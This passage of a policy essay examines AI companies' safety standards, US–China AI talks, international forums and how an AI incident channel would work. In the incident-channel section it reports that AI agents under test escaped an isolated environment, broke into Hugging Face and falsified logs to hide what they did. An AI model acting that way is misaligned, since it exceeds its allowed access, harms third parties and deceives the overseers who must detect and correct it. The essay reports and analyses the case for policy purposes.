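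Competition does not explain every weakened standard. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that such people made little difference to the risks the standard addressed, and it did not mention competitors. A better explanation might be that the change made the standard easier to meet in the month it took effect.

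### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared.

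If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could lower their standards, although none of them could go quite as low. The requirement to announce any adjustment offers real protection because it would let rivals and governments see a race begin. But the clause only permits OpenAI to lower its standards and does not show that it has done so. Fortune reported that, in the same revision, OpenAI made testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary. That change did lower its standards, but OpenAI is not known to have blamed a rival for it.

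### The pauses of 2026

Since the summer of 2026 OpenAI has mostly tightened its safety rules. During a test in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI called off the release because its researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

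A company that believed it was in a close, winner-takes-all race would be unlikely to do this. OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. An obvious explanation is that the breach changed what OpenAI believed about the danger, although fear of lawsuits and regulators could have produced the same pauses. Either way, other pressures can outweigh competition, at least for a few weeks. The pauses do not show that competition was harmless before the breach, which haste may have helped to cause.

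Some standards have also risen, with companies adopting practices similar to their rivals'. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to its own within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have now done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they could check whether it was following its safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. A pledge is easy to make, but such evaluators could provide the outside checks that promises between rivals need.

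Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He still considers the commercial race to the bottom "very real". The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic must stay near the front of the field to have this influence, and so encourages others both to copy its safeguards and to build more powerful systems. Some evidence supports this worry. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as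 fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei considers substantial because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments and says self-regulation is not enough, since a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. Google released four Gemini 4 models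 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google may have met its own safety standards with every release, but restraint by two other companies evidently did not stop it from continuing at speed.

### When warnings are good for business

Critics say the leading laboratories' warnings serve the laboratories' own commercial interests. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and rules that are expensive to follow can keep out smaller competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, is quoted by Freedom Bunker as arguing that laws aimed at laboratories with many lawyers would let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out. Critics can also point to the timing of Anthropic's announcements. The company raised $81 billion when it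 listed on the stock market on 19 November. Eleven days later Amodei announced the training delay and called for legislation, and WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.

A one-day rise can have many causes, and investors might have expected a much longer delay. According to Diario TI, Amodei also wants the law to apply only to frontier companies and to leave them open to lawsuits. Such a law seems poorly suited to protecting an incumbent from start-ups, though it could still protect Anthropic from one that grows large enough to be covered.

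The objection is a good reason to discount what companies say, whichever position they take. In March 2025 OpenAI, advising the US government on AI policy, said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. In November 2026 it argued for common standards so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. Both positions could be sincere, but both suited the company at the time. Common standards, for instance, help a developer that has already paid for safeguards by making its rivals pay too. Delays and spending on safeguards are better evidence than statements, because the company gives something up even when its motive is selfish.

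### What governments have done

Some politicians in the United States argue explicitly that regulating AI would hand victory to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. President Trump described AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership. Vice-President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry, and in the same speech warned about authoritarian regimes that use AI against other countries. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China.

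Competition has affected actual standards less than the rhetoric suggests. The ban never became law. Trump did revoke President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. This removed a real safety standard, and the administration justified its new policy by the need for American dominance in AI. But the 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so a Republican president might well have revoked it even if China had no AI industry.

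The European Union has delayed the duties that its AI Act places on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU acted partly out of worry about European competitiveness and partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, which would have been a reason for delay even without foreign competition. The delay is also weak evidence about a race to build the most powerful systems, because the Act covers general-purpose models under separate rules.

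Other jurisdictions have added requirements. California and New York have passed laws that make leading developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic says is the kind of outcome it hoped its voluntary policy would encourage. Illinois passed a narrower law in 2025 that bars AI systems from providing therapy. China has required security assessments for many public generative AI services since 2023, and in 2025 it made labels on AI-generated content compulsory. Americans who oppose regulation because of China therefore cannot assume that Chinese developers are unregulated. But many of China's rules control what people can read and say, and a model can pass those checks without being tested for whether it would help someone build a weapon.

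Governments that relax their rules are in a regulatory race only if one does so because another has, or because it expects the other to. The American examples come closest, since politicians cite a specific rival, but they tend to point to China's progress and seldom to any Chinese decision to lower safety standards.

### Whether deregulation would work

Abiri mainly asks whether deregulation would bring the security its supporters promise. He calls their view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. He rejects all three assumptions it depends on.

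Abiri disputes the claim that speed produces a lasting lead. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for an advantage that lasts months. He also argues that regulation doesn't slow innovation much, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and companies report that good governance makes development smoother. Finally, he argues that deregulation damages security. In the near term it makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier, later it spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and in the long term it leads states to deploy systems that they can't control. If every country deregulates to keep up, all of them become less safe.

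The best reply is that leads are short but not worthless. If AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, a six-month lead at the right moment could matter more than a five-year lead did in earlier technologies. The nine and two per cent figures are also a poor guide, because they compare users' ratings of chatbots, not military usefulness or the ability to do AI research. Rapid diffusion weakens Abiri's case as well as his opponents'. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, a country that regulates strictly at home may still face them from abroad, and will want the best defensive AI it can get.

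The companies' experience supports both sides on whether safeguards slow developers down. Anthropic says that it put its current safeguards in place at reasonable cost. OpenAI's monitoring requires a fifth more computing power, a burden that a rival could avoid by not monitoring. Each rule therefore has to be judged separately. The reply does not justify removing rules that burden developers little, such as a duty to report incidents. It is stronger against rules that would hold a developer back for months while its rivals carried on. Abiri is right that such a delay could still be worthwhile if the alternative is a system nobody can control, but then it matters a great deal whether the rival would delay too.

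### Labour and environmental standards

Researchers have looked for races to the bottom in other fields for decades, with mixed results. *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) compared 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that when other countries cut their labour standards, a country tended to cut its own. Governments were more likely to respond by neglecting enforcement than by repealing workers' rights, and the pattern was strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. If AI companies behave in the same way, their published policies may look stable while the testing behind them becomes less thorough.

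Countries that respond to one another can also raise their standards together. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how American states enforced federal pollution laws. States reacted to the states they competed with for investment, but he did not find that they followed only their laxer rivals, as they would in a race to the bottom.

Strict rules may also drive away less business than governments fear. Sato and Dechezleprêtre (2015), in *Asymmetric industrial energy prices and international trade*, examined trade among 42 countries and found that when the gap in energy prices between two countries widened by 10%, imports into the more expensive one rose by only about 0.2%. This may not carry over to AI, because a developer delayed by two months may believe it has lost the race entirely, while a factory that pays slightly more for energy loses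 only a few sales.

David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) explains how competition can raise standards. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and manufacturers met them rather than lose such a large market. German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars to sell in America, then had a reason to support stricter rules in Europe, where some of their competitors were less prepared. The air became cleaner even though their motive was commercial, much like the motive that critics attribute to Anthropic and OpenAI.

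Something similar may be happening in AI. OpenAI has published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A company that has to document its safety work for two large markets has less reason to maintain a weaker version for everyone else.

Vogel's mechanism works best for standards that apply to the product itself, because a government can refuse to let a dirty car into the country. It is much weaker for standards that apply to how a product is made, which is one reason labour rights are harder to protect through trade. AI rules can be of either kind. California or the EU can set conditions for models sold there, but some of the most serious risks arise while a company is training a model or using it internally to build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments at those stages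 as well. A foreign government could demand them of a company that needs customers in its country, but it would have no such leverage over a model that a company or an army never offers for sale.

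## Official talks between governments

A government worried about an AI system in another country's laboratory or army can do little about it directly, so it has to persuade the government with authority there. Only official talks can produce a promise made in a state's name, an office responsible for carrying it out, and a public text that either side can quote later.

Such promises vary in strength. A treaty is binding in international law, and an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify one. A joint statement usually has no legal force, but both governments have accepted every word of it. When each government publishes its own summary of a meeting, known as a readout, outsiders can be sure of agreement only where the two summaries match. One official's spoken account of a private conversation is even weaker, because the other side may remember it differently.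 Almost everything the United States and China have agreed about AI rests on readouts and spoken accounts.

### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would talk about the risks of AI. Officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

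Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, suggests that the two governments' choice of delegates reflected different aims. China put diplomats who specialise in the United States in charge, with its technology and industry ministries, planning commission and internet regulator in support. Beijing seems to have treated AI much as it had treated climate change, as a subject on which cooperation could steady a bad relationship. The Americans sent people who work on national security and advanced technology, and wanted a narrower conversation about risk and misuse.

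The Americans also objected to misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, above all the export controls that stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips. American officials had said before the meeting that these controls were not up for negotiation. China therefore had little to gain from detailed talks about safety except a calmer relationship, which it could get just by attending.

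The two governments also disagreed about where rules should come from. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role, with standards based on broad consensus. The United States did not endorse that and spoke instead of building "global consensus", without promising rules.

Both sides described the talks as constructive, but they agreed on little else. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* sums up the result as very limited consensus, with no agreement or material outcome. There was no joint statement or shared project. In its later article, Geopolitechs judges the meeting more favourably, arguing that it was meant to establish a channel for further talks. The lack of a prompt follow-up weakens this argument. The two sides agreed to a second round, but it had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

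### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made the clearest commitment of the Biden years at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs regards this as the first time the two countries' leaders formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. Experts in unofficial dialogues had already discussed the idea, but that alone does not show that they influenced the commitment.

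The commitment reserves the final decision for a human but does not limit the advice a machine may give. Software could detect what looks like a missile attack, estimate where the missiles will land and recommend a response. A president who accepted the recommendation within a few minutes would keep formal control, even though he had no time to check the software's conclusions. Neither government promised to keep AI out of early-warning systems, and neither offered the other a way to inspect them.

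The statement also did not require either government to give up anything it was known to want. American policy already required a human to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither country had announced a plan to automate that decision. Such a promise can still be useful, because a later government that wanted to automate the decision would have to break a public commitment. But the statement is poor evidence that official talks can restrain competition.

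### Two years without a meeting

There is no public record of another official session on AI until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. Many people expected President Trump to revive the talks when he returned to office in January 2025. According to Geopolitechs, his administration showed little enthusiasm, and the two governments mostly bargained over chips and computing power instead.

That bargaining changed China's expectations. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, but Washington had previously kept chips that powerful away from China. Trump had shown he was willing to negotiate over an export control that American officials called non-negotiable in 2024, which gave China reason to keep raising the subject.

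The gap also shows how much the Geneva talks depended on a particular US administration. No law or standing agreement obliged the next one to continue them, even though an official channel is supposed to outlast the people who open it and be more durable than a private dialogue.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced anything by then, so the public had to rely on the Chinese statement and American television interviews.

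In one interview, Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries might agree on guardrails. He did not rule it out, but said it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other". Trump thought some guardrails desirable but gave competition as the reason for not adopting them, which is the logic of a race to the bottom.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting the most powerful models. He also stressed that China was substantially behind. In the simplest race models, a leader with a comfortable lead can be careful without losing, so Bessent's confidence could have made talks easier. Trump was also confident but drew a different lesson, telling Fox that the race was mostly between two countries and that America would win it if it was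 smart.

Talks could start with keeping AI away from terrorists and criminals, since neither government wants to arm them, but a rule that kept powerful models out of private hands would hurt Chinese companies more. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download, while most of the leading American models stay on their developers' servers. Beijing might reasonably suspect that Washington was using safety to gain a commercial advantage.

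### The September talks and their two texts

The first official US-China exchange on AI in Trump's second term took place during a trade negotiation. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published on 21 September, described the exchanges at that negotiation as candid, in-depth and constructive. Three days later, the Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", during its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry listed tariffs, a trade council and an investment council among the other business, but did not say what the negotiators had discussed about AI.

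When Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, the White House announced a new dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about incidents. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* called the summit "short on breakthroughs" and suggested its main result might be the promise to keep meeting. China published its own list of outcomes the next day. The American wording in the table comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

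| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The texts match closely enough to show that the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and a channel. They differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, while China's English text uses "AI" throughout. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and no such system has ever been involved in an incident. Washington now uses the term for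 AI of every kind, so the difference may be harmless. Still, two governments that have not settled on a name for the technology are unlikely to have agreed on which accidents they must report.

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that one had already taken place. The most likely candidate is the session held during the trade talks a few days earlier. If so, the leaders presented the continuation of a trade meeting as a new dialogue.

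According to the Chinese list, the two countries' militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an autonomous weapon malfunctioned near the other side's forces, officials might have to decide whether to use that arrangement or the AI channel, and the published texts give no guidance.

The AI part of the package contained little compared with the rest. According to the White House, China planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, and anyone with customs data will be able to check whether it does. On AI, the two governments named the month of their next conversation and promised a channel, but did not publish when it would open or which office would run it.

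CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported Trump's remark that the United States would not be putting on the brakes, which suggests he had not agreed to slow down. He was willing to hear about accidents in China but not yet to accept limits on American companies.

### Bessent's speech

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which reports from the text the Treasury released. He also wanted a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

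Testing is the most promising item on this agenda, because a government can share a method without sharing how its own companies' models scored. But some methods are themselves sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains hints about how to attack one.

Bessent said the United States expected these exchanges, but nothing in the September texts obliges China to supply anything. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He therefore promised in the speech both cooperation on safety and continued competition over the technology, but did not say what would happen when a safety measure slowed one side down.

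### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit to military AI. This is his account of a conversation, and the White House did not reply when The Epoch Times asked for more detail (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

Bessent described the limit in more than one way during the interview. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first rule is much broader. If a general ordered an attack and sent in drones that chose their own targets, the attack would break the first rule but comply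 with the second, because a human launched the operation.

The Chinese account is vaguer about weapons and wider in scope. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi urged Trump to cooperate in guarding against the security risks of AI and in keeping it "under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it, because Xinhua was describing a proposal by Xi and the sentence does not mention military decisions. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons had a firmer basis, because both governments put the same commitment in writing.

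Both armies will be tempted by the narrow version. Frudd notes that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American military, but Congress has not passed them. If passed, they would place a legal duty on American commanders, which a conversation between presidents cannot do.

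Trump's remarks went beyond weapons. He announced that he and Xi would put in place "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be. He told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". His tone had changed since May, when he had thought it hard to propose guardrails to a competitor. The talks may not explain the change, because in the meantime OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and two leading American companies had called for a slower pace. Trump also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", and a president who believes this will find it very hard to accept a safety rule that would lose him the lead.

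### Whether the November round took place

Both governments kept their word if a conversation between presidents counts as a round of talks. In September The Korea Times wrote that the promised "exchange" appeared to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue.

By the end of November, there was no public sign that officials had held a working session to compare test methods and arrange how to report accidents, if that is what the promise meant. The accounts from Shenzhen describe what the presidents said to each other but do not name an AI delegation, an agenda or a date for another session. Officials may have met without announcing it, as governments often do. But the incident channel needs named offices and agreed definitions, which the presidents are unlikely to have settled themselves while also discussing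 trade and nuclear weapons.

As of the end of November, a fourth meeting was due in December at the G20 summit, to be held at Trump's Doral resort in Miami.

### Why the agendas clash

Export controls have divided the two sides since Geneva. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The steps also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could get around the older controls by renting computing power on chips they were not allowed to import. Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them because China was trying to build its own.

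The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new restrictions, but they reduce what China can hope to get from talks. At every stage, Beijing has asked for access to chips, and just before the summit Washington moved further from granting it. A Chinese official who proposed sharing sensitive test results with the Americans would have to explain at home what China was getting in return.

American officials have a safety argument for the controls as well as a commercial one. Fewer chips for China should mean a larger American lead, which in the race models allows the leader to be more careful. But this works only if the leader does take more care, and if the controls don't make a hostile rival more willing to take risks. Nobody knows which effect is stronger in this case. Bessent said that American companies should stay at the frontier because their models are the best defence against "dangerous"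 Chinese ones. He did not claim that the companies would use the extra time to be more careful.

According to Frudd, Bessent also told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from" Chinese models. That is wrong, because American AI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July, as OpenAI has acknowledged. The mistake could damage the incident channel in particular, because an official who thinks only the other country's models are dangerous will expect to receive warnings but never to send them.

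The two governments attach different meanings even to words they share. In September they agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) that fairness included not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". Bessent told CNBC in November that America was ahead in the AI race and must stay ahead. By Wang's definition, this policy is unfair and the chip controls are the clearest example of it, whereas in Bessent's view a responsible government should try to keep its lead.

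#### Trade ministries and security ministries

In both the US and Chinese governments, responsibility for AI talks has moved from security officials and diplomats to economic officials. The Geneva talks, run by the first group, produced nothing despite the security experts involved. In 2026 the Treasury secretary is Washington's main public representative on the subject, and China's commerce ministry announced the first exchange. This shift has advantages because trade negotiators already meet regularly, have the attention of both presidents, and can offset a concession in one area with a gain in another.

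The officials at the talks do not control the policies they are discussing. The Commerce Department is responsible for the chip rules, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had differed with the Treasury over them. Treasury Secretary Bessent played down the disagreement after Shenzhen and said that everyone was following the president's instructions. But he cannot grant Chinese negotiators the better chips they want on his own authority, which is one reason so much has to wait until Trump and Xi meet. The same problem affects weapons. Bessent announced an understanding about military decisions, but Hegseth's department would have to apply it.

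China may also want its diplomats back in charge. *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a supplement produced by Chinese state media and carried by the Los Angeles Times, says that Wang described a division of labour agreed by the two leaders. Political and diplomatic channels would coordinate, the militaries would talk regularly, and trade and finance departments would strengthen their contacts. AI falls under all of these areas, so no ministry may feel responsible for sending the right engineers to talks about it.

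Including AI in the trade talks also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) reported that the countries' "fragile" trade truce was due to expire in January. In a call shortly before Shenzhen, the American trade representative pressed China to keep its promises on farm purchases and critical minerals, while China complained about American restrictions. If the truce collapsed, the AI exchange could end too, even if neither side had changed its mind about the dangers of AI.

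Moving AI to a security channel would not remove this risk. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks and several military contacts with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to the island. China has cut off useful talks to protest something else, and the United States has similarly used chips to seek trade concessions. An incident channel would be most valuable during a crisis, when one side may also be most tempted to stop answering.

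The best protection might be to separate the routine work from the politics. Two technical offices could keep comparing definitions and test methods during a tariff dispute between their governments if both presidents had agreed in advance not to interfere, but they made no such promise in the September texts.

### Forums with more countries

Other governments have an interest in how the United States and China handle AI, since a dangerous system built in either country would put people elsewhere at risk. They have tried to bring both into larger meetings, but the forums that include both have little power over either.

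The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Because they had to agree on every word, the declaration was a stronger record than separate summaries from each government, but it set no limit on any system. In Seoul the following May, the most specific promises came from companies, and no government could enforce them. Sixteen developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would manage severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below a threshold.

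Later summits paid more attention to investment and access to the technology. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States, China and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration. It relied on voluntary measures, which are easier for rivals to agree to than binding ones.

The United Nations has a wider membership and moves more slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Countries use the dialogue to compare experience and discuss cooperation, but it cannot write binding rules. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it does not cover the subject of Bessent's Shenzhen announcement. The UN Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each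 veto its resolutions.

A forum with fewer members can produce agreements with more legal force. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that focuses on human rights, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it under Biden. China is not a party. The convention does not apply to national defence, and countries can exempt activities that protect their national security.

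The Trump administration opposes giving any international body authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control" by such bodies. He repeated in New Delhi that it rejected global governance of AI. When the General Assembly voted on the members of the scientific panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

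China's stated position is nearly the reverse. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for rules based on broad consensus, with the United Nations at the centre, and in 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. This position serves Chinese interests, although it also sounds more favourable to safety. The initiative condemns "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that keep other countries from developing AI, and Beijing sees the American chip controls in roughly those terms. If the US government accepted the initiative as the basis for safety rules, it would be accepting a criticism of its own export policy. China would also have many allies in the General Assembly, where most members are developing countries that want access to the technology.

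These positions leave more room for a bilateral agreement than for a global one. Trump can accept "moderate regulations" with Xi without handing authority to the United Nations, and Xi can agree to them while still preferring the UN. Both have reason to like a bilateral agreement because no third country can delay it. But third countries would share the danger if the two got it wrong, and would have to rely on the two governments' readouts to learn what they had agreed.

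## How an AI incident channel would work

An incident channel is for the hours after something has gone wrong, when each government is trying to find out what happened and whether anyone intended it. On the line that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, a warning would start with a company noticing that its AI had done something dangerous and reporting it to its own government. Officials there would decide whether the event was serious enough to pass on. If so, a named office would send a notice to the other government, which would check it and reply.

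Very little of this exists yet. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House had not said what would count as an incident. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the two governments had not settled what information they would share either. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments later confirmed a further session on AI for 27 November, but neither is known to have published an account of it.

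Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea, which predates the agreement, to the 2023 summit near San Francisco, where Chinese leaders seemed to want a "red phone" for AI emergencies. In Geneva the next year, however, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

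### What the company knows

Nobody can send a warning until somebody notices the incident, and the developer may not be the first to notice. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were supposed to be taking a hacking test in an isolated environment. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, says they falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

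OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI therefore could not have warned anyone for a week after the attack ended. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have known about an intrusion from American servers for days before anyone in America could explain it.

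The line therefore has to let governments ask questions as well as send warnings. A government whose hospital or bank is under attack must be able to ask whether an AI from the other country is behind it, without waiting for a developer to discover the problem and admit it. The other government can answer only if the evidence survives and someone can trace the agent to whoever was running it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends rules on both, because developers now largely decide for themselves what evidence to keep.

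### What the law makes a company report

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. No U.S. federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills to change this have stalled in Congress, according to Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin in Delo. In September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadline. The president's new Super Intelligence Force, which is not a regulator, is working on ways to report breaches and hacks.

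California has had an incident reporting law since January 2026. It covers harm from a catastrophe, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a few other events, such as a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. GovAI notes that California officials judged the Hugging Face breach below the reporting threshold. An event that led OpenAI to pause part of its training did not trigger the duty to report, presumably because nobody was hurt. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets the usual deadline at 72 hours.

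The European Union goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its voluntary code of practice suggests reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But GovAI finds that the EU does not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The EU also has no part in the US channel with Beijing.

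Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than any in America or Europe. But they apply to the operator of the affected network, so they may not cover a Chinese developer whose agent does damage abroad. Lee and Hedlin see a different weakness. The Chinese state has ample power over companies but divides oversight of AI among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and others. Many of the people best able to understand an accident work at private research institutes, which cannot demand a company's internal logs.

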